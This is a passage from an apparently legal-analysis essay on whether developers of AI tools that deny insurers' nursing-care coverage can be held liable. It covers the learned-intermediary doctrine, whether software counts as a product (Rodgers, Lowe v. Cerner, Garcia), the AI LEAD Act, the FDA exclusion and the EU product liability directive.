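Sterling argued that a maker need not warn about reactions that only a few unusually sensitive people suffer. The judges replied that a warning on a prescription drug can protect such people, because a doctor who knows the early symptoms can watch for them. They mentioned the learned intermediary to explain why Sterling should have warned Cornish's doctors. Sterling also blamed those doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court held that Sterling was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done" if it had not made reasonable efforts to warn them, and not liable if it had. A developer that lists its tool's weaknesses in a manual that reviewers never open is in much the same position as Sterling with its product cards.

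Later courts gave fuller reasons for the rule. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge John Minor Wisdom stressed that the prescribing doctor knows the drug and the patient and weighs the benefits against the dangers. The Arkansas Supreme Court likewise said in 1991, in a passage quoted in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce court filing, that the rule presupposes "an independent medical decision" that the drug is appropriate. Courts also worried that manufacturers' warnings to patients would undermine trust in doctors, that companies had no practical way to reach patients, and that patients would not understand the technical information. Reed Smith adds that a frightened patient might refuse a drug she needs to stay alive.

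Under section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts consult, a maker must give reasonable warnings to prescribers and any other clinicians "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that those clinicians will not be in that position.

Section 6(d) covers only warnings and instructions. Section 6(c) deals separately with defective design, so a maker that warns every doctor can still be liable for a badly designed product. The design test for drugs and devices is lenient, because a product fails it only if reasonable providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it for any class of patients. Section 6 applies only to products that can legally be sold on prescription. Nobody prescribes a program that predicts how long a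 patient will need nursing care, so a developer would have to persuade a court to extend the rule by analogy.

### When no doctor weighs the risk

Courts have made exceptions to the doctrine where the doctor's role was too small to protect the patient. Glynn Davis caught polio after taking Wyeth's vaccine at a mass immunization clinic in Montana. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Merrill, 1968), a federal appeals court held that Wyeth had to warn people like him directly, because no doctor at the clinic weighed the risk for each person. In 1985 a New York court reached a similar result for a travelers' vaccine, because the company knew that clinics ordinarily gave it without assessing each person's risk. The same year, the highest court in Massachusetts required makers of oral contraceptives to warn women directly. It reasoned that women often chose the pill on their own and saw the prescribing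 doctor only once a year.

The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al.* (O'Hern, 1999). Wyeth had advertised Norplant, a contraceptive that a doctor implants under the skin of the arm, on television and in women's magazines. The women who sued said the advertisements praised its convenience but did not mention that removal could be painful and leave scars. By five votes to two, the court held that a company that markets a prescription drug directly to patients must also warn them. Meeting federal labeling rules creates a presumption that the warning is adequate. A doctor's involvement does not necessarily clear the company, and a jury can divide the blame between them.

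In the opinion, Justice O'Hern treated the doctrine as an exception that depends on the reasons for it. When all of those reasons are absent, he wrote, the doctrine "simply drops out of the calculus" and ordinary tort law applies. He noted that managed care, in which insurers supervise treatment to control its cost, had left doctors less time to explain risks. But a federal appeals court applying Texas law held that the doctrine did cover Norplant, and few states followed New Jersey.

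West Virginia rejected the doctrine altogether. Nancy Gellner's estate was suing her doctor and the maker of a drug he had prescribed, and the maker asked the state's highest court to adopt the doctrine. Chief Justice Davis (2007), in *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl*, declined, citing changes in the drug industry and in relations between doctors and patients. Justice Maynard (2007), in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, agreed in a separate opinion, objecting that the doctrine would leave a small-town doctor in the lawsuit while the drug company dropped out. The conservative Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* criticized the court for relying on the spread of drug advertising in a case that involved none. The legislature restored the doctrine by statute in 2016. In 2022, Washington's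 highest court said that every state had adopted it in some form.

Courts still regularly apply the doctrine in drug cases. In March 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for Eli Lilly against a man who blamed the company for his stroke, because he had not proved causation under the doctrine, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026).

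### Software that advises doctors

Legal scholars mostly expect developers of medical AI to use this defense. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, list it among the defenses open to makers of systems whose reasoning users cannot inspect. They also point out a limit from *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), in which the Washington Supreme Court held that warning surgeons about a surgical robot did not satisfy the maker's separate duty to warn the hospital that bought it.

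Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish software that advises clinicians from chatbots that advise patients directly. They think the learned-intermediary doctrine may still protect developers of software for clinicians against failure-to-warn claims, but has no basis when no clinician is involved. They cite no ruling that applies the doctrine to clinical AI. In 2026, Jamie Lanphear, who defends companies in product cases, reviewed the defenses available to makers of consumer health chatbots and did not include the doctrine, which supports their view of chatbots.

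Other scholars doubt that the doctrine suits modern AI even when a doctor is present. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, calls applying it to opaque AI a "categorical mismatch". Xu argues that the doctrine assumes the doctor is well placed to spot a danger, but that a language model can support a false recommendation with convincing invented evidence that a busy doctor has little chance of catching. In Xu's hypothetical example, a program recommends the full dose of a blood thinner for an 82-year-old and cites a nonexistent guideline to justify it. The patient meets all three criteria for a half dose, when two would be enough. The example only partly supports Xu's argument, since the doctor could have found those criteria in the drug's prescribing information. Xu's stronger point is that the program saves no time if the doctor has to check every source it cites.

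Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that courts that put too much faith in doctors' expertise and federal regulation will deny injured patients fair compensation. *A New Intermediary* (2025), which the law firm Winston & Strawn wrote with drug makers in mind, argues instead that the doctrine should expand to cover doctors working with AI, and perhaps AI acting alone. If a program became the learned intermediary, a drug company could satisfy its duty by warning the program, and the program's developer might then inherit the doctor's job of warning the patient.

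### The argument for extending it to denials

Apparently no court has applied the learned-intermediary doctrine to a coverage denial. The three class actions over nH Predict and PxDx included no failure-to-warn claims, so the judges had no reason to consider it. A developer who wanted the protection would have to show that the person handling the denial resembles a prescribing doctor, meaning someone who knows the tool's limits, judges independently, owes the patient loyalty, and can overrule the tool.

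The table applies these four premises to three people. The treating doctor uses decision software to help plan a patient's care. The batch reviewer is an insurer's doctor who signs denials in batches. The care coordinator is an insurer's nurse or therapist who recommends how long to cover a stay and whose employer scores her on how closely she follows the tool's predictions.

| Premise | Treating doctor | Batch reviewer | Scored coordinator |
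|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the tool's limits | If the developer or hospital explains them | Only if the insurer passes them on | Partly, from daily use |
| Judges independently | Usually, after examining the patient | No, if the files stay closed | Under pressure to agree |
| Owes the patient loyalty | Yes | Works for the insurer | Works for the insurer |
| Can overrule the tool | Yes | Yes, by opening the file | Yes, at a risk to her job |

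A notice that a tool sometimes makes mistakes isn't enough to teach a doctor its limits. A warning could have helped Maxine Cornish because it would have given her doctors a symptom to look for. For a tool that predicts nursing stays, a useful warning would name the patients for whom its estimates are badly wrong and the facts it leaves out, such as whether a patient lives alone. A treating doctor could then discount the estimate for a patient who lives alone. A batch reviewer may never receive the warning, since the developer deals with whoever bought the software. If *Taylor* required a separate warning to the buyer, a patient could argue that warning only the buyer is also not enough. A coordinator may learn more about the tool's errors from her own cases than from any manual, but only if she finds out what happened to patients after their coverage ended.

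The treating doctor comes closest to exercising the independent judgment Judge Wisdom described. The batch reviewer is closer to the Montana clinic, where nobody weighed the risk for each person. If Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim, as the plaintiffs allege, they did not weigh individual cases either. Xu would treat a program as close to autonomous if, in practice, clinicians accept its output 99 percent of the time. That test needs some care, because clinicians would also nearly always agree with a program that was nearly always right. The scored coordinator can form her own opinion, perhaps after speaking to the therapists at the nursing facility, but her score gets worse each time she acts on it. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, argues that the comparison with the learned intermediary becomes strained when proper oversight depends on arrangements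 outside the clinician's control. The coordinator's score is such an arrangement, because her employer sets it.

The doctrine assumes that the intermediary is loyal to the patient, and that assumption fails for both of the insurer's employees. One reason for the doctrine was to protect the patient's relationship with her doctor, and she has no such relationship with a reviewer she has never met. A reviewer does have professional duties, which some medical boards can enforce. But the reviewer works for a company that saves money when it denies care, while the law expects the treating doctor to put the patient first.

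The developer's strongest point is that the people using the tool can overrule it. An insurer's reviewer can approve the care with a signature, which the patient's own doctor cannot do. In the Restatement's terms, that reviewer is in a position to reduce the risk of harm, as is a coordinator who can extend a stay. But the Restatement also asks whether the maker had reason to know that they would not be in that position. Staff who risk being fired for overruling the tool, as the Lokken plaintiffs allege, are hardly in a position to reduce the risk. A developer that supplies reports scoring coordinators against its own predictions can't easily claim it had no idea that they felt pressure to agree.

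A developer might instead name the patient's own doctor as the intermediary. The doctor treating the woman with the hip fracture knew that her coverage was ending. He could have protested and asked for more days, but he had no power to grant them himself. He had also probably never seen the tool or any warning about it.

### Where the duty would go

In drug cases, the patient still has a claim under the doctrine because the doctor must pass on the warning. Etkin and Joralemon point out that the law enforces this duty through malpractice suits and the rules on informed consent. Justice Maynard complained that this left the local doctor to face the lawsuit alone. After a denial under a private employer's plan, the patient may have no one left to sue. Since *Davila*, federal law has generally barred damages suits against the insurer and its reviewers, so if the developer met its duty by warning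 the reviewer, the patient could not sue the reviewer, who now had that duty. If the woman had bought her own policy in California, the doctrine would harm her less, because *Wilson* lets a patient sue a reviewer personally.

It is also unclear what a warning would achieve. A patient warned of a drug's side effects can refuse the drug, but she cannot stop her insurer from using a prediction. At best, the woman with the hip fracture might have learned from the denial letter that day 16 came from the average stay of similar patients and that the program did not account for her dizziness. That could have persuaded her to file the fast appeal before she went home. To argue this, she could draw an analogy to *Himes v. Somatics*, a 2024 medical device case. The California Supreme Court held there that a patient can prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning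 and that a prudent patient would then have declined the treatment. She would argue that the insurer would have passed on the developer's warning and that a prudent patient would then have appealed. A jury might doubt that a prudent patient would have appealed, since few patients do.

### The best reply for developers

The developer's best reply is that the doctrine does not depend on how careful a particular doctor was. Under *Sterling*, a company that makes reasonable efforts to warn is not liable, even if the doctor ignores the warning. Without that rule, drug companies would pay for every careless prescription. By the same reasoning, a developer can argue that the insurer is responsible for a reviewer who signs denials without reading them. The insurer hires the reviewers, sets their workload and holds the medical records, while the developer may not know the patients' names. California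 requires a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary, and Medicare's trial of AI review requires one for every denial. A developer can reasonably expect its customers to obey such rules.

The learned-intermediary defense is a good argument for an outside firm that sold a tool for planning care, described its limits clearly, and never learned that the insurer's doctors were signing denials without reading them. It is much weaker for a firm that designed the screen on which a reviewer approves fifty denials at once, or whose usage records show that nobody opens the files. A New York court required a vaccine maker to warn travelers because the company knew how clinics gave the vaccine, and software firms often know far more about how their customers use a product.

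The reply fails when the developer also employs the reviewers, as the technology companies in the Medicare trial do. UnitedHealth is in a similar position because it owns naviHealth, which uses nH Predict. A doctor or nurse employed by the developer does not stand between the developer and the patient, and a warning to that person reaches only the developer's staff.

An independent vendor may have a better defense in general products law, which often lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable business customer to pass on warnings if that reliance is reasonable. This rule suits the sale of software to an insurer because the intermediary need not be a doctor or have a relationship with the patient. But the vendor would have to show what it knew about how the insurer handled denials, including whether anyone read the files.

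## Whether the software is a product and its developer liable for defects

The learned-intermediary defense applies only to claims that a developer failed to warn. The hip-fracture patient may instead claim that the tool was badly made and that no warning would have fixed it. Products liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product without having bought anything from it. In some cases strict liability applies, and the person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. That would help the patient, who has no contract with the developer and cannot see how its engineers worked. But strict liability covers only products, and courts have often refused to treat software as one.

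### What counts as a defect

American law recognizes defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. The table gives the tests from the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, with invented examples.

| Defect | Test | Example in a tool that predicts days of care |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | A faulty update makes one insurer's copy read ages from the wrong column, so it predicts 16 days where the developer's model would give 30 |
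| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | Every copy gives a single number, although similar patients needed anywhere from 10 to 30 days |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | The developer knows that the tool underestimates stays for people who live alone, and does not tell insurers |

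Only the manufacturing test is fully strict. The design and warning tests depend on what a reasonable maker would have foreseen and done, which brings them close to negligence. Copies of a program are almost always identical, so most claims over a prediction tool would concern its design. The patient would usually need an expert to describe a better tool, such as one that showed the range of likely stays or set no end date until a nurse had entered the therapist's latest notes.

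Some states test for a defect by asking whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test fits badly here because the insurer is the customer and may have got the tool it expected. The patient resembles a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, and courts generally let such bystanders sue.

Another limit is the economic loss rule, which leaves purely financial losses to contract law. If the patient had stayed in the facility and paid the $7,000 herself, she would probably have no products claim against the developer, but an injury from the fall could give her one.

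### Why courts have hesitated over software

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other items, such as electricity, also count if people distribute and use them in much the same way. Software fits this definition awkwardly because a program written for one customer looks like a service, and a program that produces text or numbers looks like a source of information. Most early software disputes were between businesses over lost money, so courts could settle them under contract law without considering whether a program could injure a person.

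Courts had already ruled, in cases about books, on whether information is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, partly because the threat of liability would discourage authors and publishers. But the court accepted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, compared a chart to a compass, and suggested in passing that faulty software might be a product too.

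A prediction of 16 days falls somewhere between the encyclopedia and the chart. A therapist who reads it alongside her own notes treats it as one opinion among several, while an insurer that stops paying on the predicted day uses it more like a compass.

### A bail score that was not a product

The closest ruling on a prediction tool concerns bail. A New Jersey court released a man before trial, and days later he allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son, Christian. The state's judges had access to the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates how likely a defendant is to flee or commit another crime. Rodgers brought a claim under the state's products liability statute against the foundation responsible for the formula.

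In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Rodgers's suit for two reasons. The foundation did not distribute the score commercially, which Rodgers did not dispute on appeal. The score was also a formula, neither tangible nor "remotely" analogous to something tangible. The judges agreed with the trial court that information, guidance and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise serious free-speech concerns. Rodgers argued that the formula's defects made the bail system unsafe. The court answered that the statute applies to defective products, "not to anything that causes harm or fails to achieve its ...".

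The trial judge had also ruled that the score did not replace a judge's decision and "merely informs" it, according to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), a statement from the foundation that won. This ruling would be very useful to a developer of a tool like nH Predict, which is also a formula that estimates a risk. UnitedHealth already says that the tool guides care planning and does not make decisions.

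The ruling has limits as a precedent because the appeals court marked it as non-precedential and was only predicting how New Jersey's own courts would interpret a statute that does not define "product". The point about commercial distribution also doesn't apply when a vendor charges insurers for its tool, but a patient would still have to answer the argument about information.

### A hospital order that started too late

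Cases about hospital software have turned out differently. In April 2016 a surgeon removed 25-year-old Michael Taylor's gall bladder at a Virginia hospital. Because he had sleep apnea, she wanted the staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously overnight. At 4:34 p.m. she entered the order in software made by Cerner, choosing "daily" and "once" from its menus. She did not know that choosing "once" would move the start to 10 the next morning, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy.

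The order screen still displayed 4:34 p.m. because Cerner had hard-coded that display and the hospital could not change it. The real start time appeared on a later list of all 30 of her orders, but the monitoring order came last, and she could sign the list without scrolling down to it. Around 10:30 the next morning she found Taylor unresponsive. Lack of oxygen had damaged his brain, and he can no longer walk.

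Taylor's family settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and his grandmother sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner. Yeary (2020), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, connected that ruling to the principle that a manufacturer is not liable for changes its customers make later. The Fourth Circuit reversed the ruling by two votes to one in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). The hospital had chosen 10 a.m., but Cerner had built the misleading display and the button that approved every order at once, and a jury could find that both were design defects.

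The grandmother's experts persuaded the appeals court by citing published usability standards for health records, including one that software should help users avoid and undo errors. Cerner had called these standards too generic. It also helped that a competitor's program the surgeon had used at another hospital had not moved the start times of her orders.

On causation, the trial judge had faulted the experts for not ruling out mistakes by the nurses, the surgeon and the hospital. The Fourth Circuit held that under Virginia law an injury can have several causes, so the grandmother had to show only that the software was one of them. Cerner could avoid liability on this ground only by proving that someone else's negligence was the sole cause.

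In 2009, a doctor at another hospital had also complained to Cerner that the software delayed a medication order until the next day. Cerner responded by brightening the displayed start time at that hospital. The judges held that a jury could treat the complaint as notice of the danger. They added that Cerner had a duty to warn the surgeon who used the program as well as the hospital that bought it. Boranian (2022), on the same defense lawyers' blog, questioned the basis for this claim, since the hospital had used the system for years without incident. A similar complaint could matter to a patient whose insurer had told its vendor that the tool was cutting people off too early.

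A reviewer's screen that allows fifty denials with one click is much like the surgeon's list of 30 orders, but one difference favors the vendor. The surgeon wanted the right care for her patient, and the software defeated that intention. A reviewer who signs a batch without opening the files has chosen not to look, so the vendor can argue that its program did what the reviewer asked.

*Lowe* also barely addresses whether software is a product. Virginia applies negligence rules to claims over defective goods, and the appeal depended on whether Cerner's design was careless. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts in that circuit. Cerner could also still argue at trial that a sophisticated hospital should have protected its own staff, a defense that would suit a vendor selling to insurers.

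### Chatbots, social media and the design of an app

Recent rulings on consumer software have gone further. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. He had spent months on the company's app talking to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that its app was a service and that its chatbots' output was protected speech.

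In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected both arguments at that early stage. The judge ruled that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app itself and not from ideas or expressions within it. Her complaint alleged such defects, including the lack of age checks and the programming that gave chatbots human mannerisms. The judge relied on an earlier Florida case in which a man blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver who hit him. The trial court there treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how it worked and not anything it expressed.

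Courts had already split over whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, although she did not consider its recommendation algorithms. The same year a federal judge in California found some functions of several platforms similar enough to tangible goods to be treated as products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as extending that reasoning to AI systems. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, so a plaintiff can sometimes win without persuading a court that software is a product.

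*Garcia* is one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which the judge assumed the mother's allegations were true. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

The Florida distinction gives the hip-fracture patient a way around *Rodgers* if she chooses her complaint carefully. She would be challenging information if she claimed that 16 days was the wrong number, but a design if she claimed that the program ended coverage automatically and hid the therapist's notes from the reviewer. Her best factual point, that the model was trained on stays that insurers had cut short, is harder to classify. A developer would say that this concerns the content of a prediction, and she would say that choosing the training data is as much a design decision as choosing the steel for a ladder. Her argument seems better,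 but no court in these cases has had to decide the question.

### A tool that nobody sold

If the insurer's own subsidiary built the tool and only the insurer uses it, a strict liability claim would probably fail on the point that Rodgers did not contest. Strict liability applies to firms in the business of selling or distributing products, and nobody has sold or distributed this tool. The patient would lose less than it seems, because the developer and the insurer belong to the same company, and she could still sue that company for careless review wherever federal law allows it.

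nH Predict, the tool at the center of the class actions, may not fit this description. If naviHealth ran it for Humana, as Humana's members say, then naviHealth supplied the tool to a competitor of its parent company, which looks commercial. But naviHealth could argue that it sold care management and only used the program to do that work. Courts usually treat hospitals this way, as providers of services rather than sellers of the needles they use.

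### A cut-off that the insurer sets

An outside vendor's program might estimate the probability that a patient needs more days of care and let each insurer set the cut-off below which a request is denied. The vendor will say that the insurer made the harmful choice. *Lowe* answers much of this argument, because the hospital there chose the harmful default and Cerner could still be liable for the features around it. A vendor might be liable if its program let an insurer choose a cut-off without showing how many requests for necessary care that cut-off would deny. The vendor would be harder to blame for the cut-off itself, unless it recommended one or shipped the program with a dangerous default.

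The vendor has a stronger defense if the insurer altered the program in a way the vendor could not have expected, such as by turning an approve-only tool into one that denies care.

### A general-purpose model inside the vendor's program

A vendor may rent its language model from another company. If the model's summary omits a patient's dizziness and she falls, the vendor may blame that company. Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component. It is also liable for harm caused by a defect in the finished product if it substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration caused the defect.

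The judge applied this rule to AI in ruling on Garcia's claims against Google. She held that Google would not be a component maker merely because Character Technologies had used similar technology that Google made publicly available. But she let the claims continue because Garcia also alleged that the chatbot's underlying model began at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and supplied computing power essential to the app.

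A company has a good defense if it sells the same model to everyone and its terms forbid using the model for coverage decisions without human review. A model that sometimes omits a detail isn't necessarily defective as a component, because some errors that are acceptable in a drafting assistant are unacceptable in a medical reviewer. The defense is weaker if the company's engineers helped the vendor adapt the model to denial letters or tested it on patients' files.

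### A tool designed to deny

A program can work as designed and still injure people because its developer built it to reduce payments. Suppose a vendor promises insurers a fifth fewer nursing days and delivers them by predicting that every patient will need only as long a stay as the fastest-recovering quarter. The program matches its specification, so it has no manufacturing defect. It would also pass a test based on the insurer's expectations, because the insurer received what it was promised.

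The design test suits this case better because it evaluates the specification. As an alternative design, the program could predict the typical stay and send uncertain cases to a nurse. The vendor would reply that the program's benefit is its savings, which keep premiums down. That is a fair point about care nobody needs, but it is hard to see why a court should also count savings from care that the plan had promised to cover.

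If a patient can prove that the vendor meant to deny covered care, her claim may fall outside products law. She could then allege recklessness or fraud, which can support punitive damages. A products claim is more useful when the vendor's intent is unclear and her only evidence is the program and its results.

### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would settle much of this by declaring AI systems to be products. It defines them broadly enough to include programs that follow fixed rules, so it would probably cover a code-matching system like Cigna's PxDx. It counts financial injury as harm and the choice of training data as part of a system's design, and the latter would answer the developer's argument about information.

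The bill would let individuals, classes and attorneys general sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express warranty, or selling a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. It would be liable for the last of these even if it had been careful. A patient would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but not if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". A tool designed to deny care might well meet that standard.

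A deployer, such as an insurer, is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. Changing a setting that the developer built for insurers to change would not count as either. If the developer is in the lawsuit and can pay, a court must dismiss a deployer that did neither. An insurer that used a defective tool as its developer intended could therefore be dismissed from the case, leaving the developer to pay any damages.

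The bill also has a gap for tools that nobody sells. Its definition of a developer includes a firm that builds a system for its own commercial use, but its tests for defective design and strict liability apply to the system "at the time of sale or distribution". An insurer whose own engineers built the program would argue that it never sold or distributed it.

The AI LEAD Act's biggest effect on denials might be to give patients a claim where state law is displaced, though its text does not mention this. ERISA and the Medicare Advantage clause displace state law, but the Act would create a federal claim, and ERISA says that it does not override other federal statutes. A patient in Florence Corcoran's position might then have a remedy if software contributed to the denial. Insurers would certainly answer that Congress meant ERISA's own remedies to be exclusive, and a court would have to reconcile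 the two statutes. If Congress wants the bill to cover employer plans, it should state that in the text.

The bill has not advanced. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King became cosponsors on March 18, 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as the latest action in June. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

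At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley said of AI agents that "they're a product" (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). He plans another bill that would make developers liable for designing AI recklessly and users liable for deploying it recklessly. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trump administration officials prefer to rely on existing liability law, but it remains unsettled whether the developer or the user would pay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

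Democrats will control both chambers from January and plan legislation on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The debate is mostly about agents that hack computer systems and chatbots that harm children. A bill written for those dangers might define harm or AI systems too narrowly to help someone whose nursing coverage ended early.

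### Why the FDA does not review these tools

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before doctors can use them. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The statute's examples of such support include the "determination of health benefit eligibility" and the analysis of past claims to predict how much care people will use.

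Read literally, the exclusion might not cover an insurer's tool, because an insurer is not a health care facility. But that would help a patient little, because a program is a device only if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and deciding payment is not obviously such a purpose. Congress let the FDA regulate some of the excluded software as devices if it finds a serious danger to health, but not administrative software.

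No federal agency therefore has to test a coverage tool for safety before an insurer uses it, and its developer has no duty to report injuries to the FDA. A patient also cannot cite a violation of device rules as evidence of a defect. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), however, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA's most rigorous form of approval protects a device's maker from most state-law claims about its safety. A developer of coverage software has no such approval, so it cannot use this defense against her.

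The more a company presents its tool as a guide to a patient's care, as UnitedHealth has done with nH Predict, the less the tool looks like administrative software. Congress separately excluded some programs that advise clinicians from the definition of a medical device, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A tool might not qualify if neither the nurse nor the therapist can examine its reasoning. A company therefore has reason to call its tool administrative when it wants to avoid FDA review and clinical when it is accused of letting software decide coverage.

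### Software under the European directive

The European Parliament and Council's Directive 2024/2853, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), names software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the vendor supplies it over the internet. The directive replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU member states must write it into national law by the same date. Tools already in use stay under the old rules, but a substantial change, which can include retraining, can bring them under the new ones.

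The directive makes several of the hard cases easier. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a firm that develops a product for its own use, so an insurer would not escape liability for an in-house program merely because nobody sold it. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, which could include the supplier of a language model. A company that sells someone else's software under its own brand is liable as its manufacturer, and so is a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control.

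A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes these easier to prove.

In a European claim about a defect, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form, and it must protect trade secrets. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth did not get nH Predict's source code or data because these seemed irrelevant to their claim that the insurer broke a promise. The code and data would be highly relevant to a European claim that the software was defective.

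The directive also creates presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

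In a claim over a prediction tool, the presumption for complex cases is the useful one for the patient. A broken hip is not a typical result of a wrong prediction in the way that a burn is a typical result of a faulty battery, and a program that predicts 16 days has not obviously malfunctioned.

### Would a refused payment count?

The directive would not cover a refusal of payment alone, because it compensates only death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. A patient who paid for her own nursing care and recovered well would have no claim under it. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, makes the same point about sellers of AI agents, who will be liable for harm to people but not for money their customers lose.

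Liability is harder to decide when an injury follows a refusal. The hip-fracture patient's broken bone would be the kind of damage product liability covers, and her medical costs and lost income would count as losses resulting from it. The developer would first argue that its program handles money and that nobody expects physical safety from it. She would reply that a program for ending nursing coverage foreseeably sends frail people home.

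The developer would also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's highest court held under the old rules that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed its instruction to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. The case would help a software developer less, because the directive expressly covers software and AI systems, and an insurer can act on their output without any choice by the patient. But a court could still distinguish a program that ends coverage from one that only displays an estimate.

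If a court accepted her claim, the insurer's part in the denial would not reduce what the developer owed her, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's conduct contributed to the damage. Her own carelessness could reduce the award.

The directive would usually not cover the insurer unless it had built or substantially modified the program. In many European countries a public body or a statutory sickness fund pays for care, and patients challenge its refusals through administrative or social courts. A public body that wrote its own program might also argue that the directive does not apply because it did not use the program in a commercial activity.

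Claims that a deployer used software carelessly depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps. Lawmakers are divided over whether to bring separate rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, October 2026).

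## What counts as human review of a denial

An insurer or developer accused of letting software deny care usually answers that a person made the decision. UnitedHealth makes this argument in the nH Predict case, and an outside vendor would use it to claim that the reviewer was a learned intermediary. A growing number of American laws require a person to take part in denials, but they differ in what that person has to do and mostly leave enforcement to regulators.

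### Signing, reading and deciding afresh

Suppose a program predicts that the hip-fracture patient can go home after 16 days. A reviewer who merely signs sees the patient's name, the predicted date and a button. A reviewer who reads the record learns from the therapist's notes that the patient is dizzy when she stands, but may still assume that the program has accounted for it. A reviewer who makes a new decision works out whether the patient still needs nursing care, and can extend her coverage without asking permission or being penalized.

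All three reviewers can produce the same denial letter with the same signature, so the letter proves little about the review. Better evidence would be which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, how often reviewers disagree with the program, and what happens to those who do. In some cases, the time spent can be enough to settle the question. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each file gets through 48 in an eight-hour day, but would get through 24,000 at the 1.2 seconds per claim that patients allege against Cigna.

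### What Medicare Advantage insurers must do

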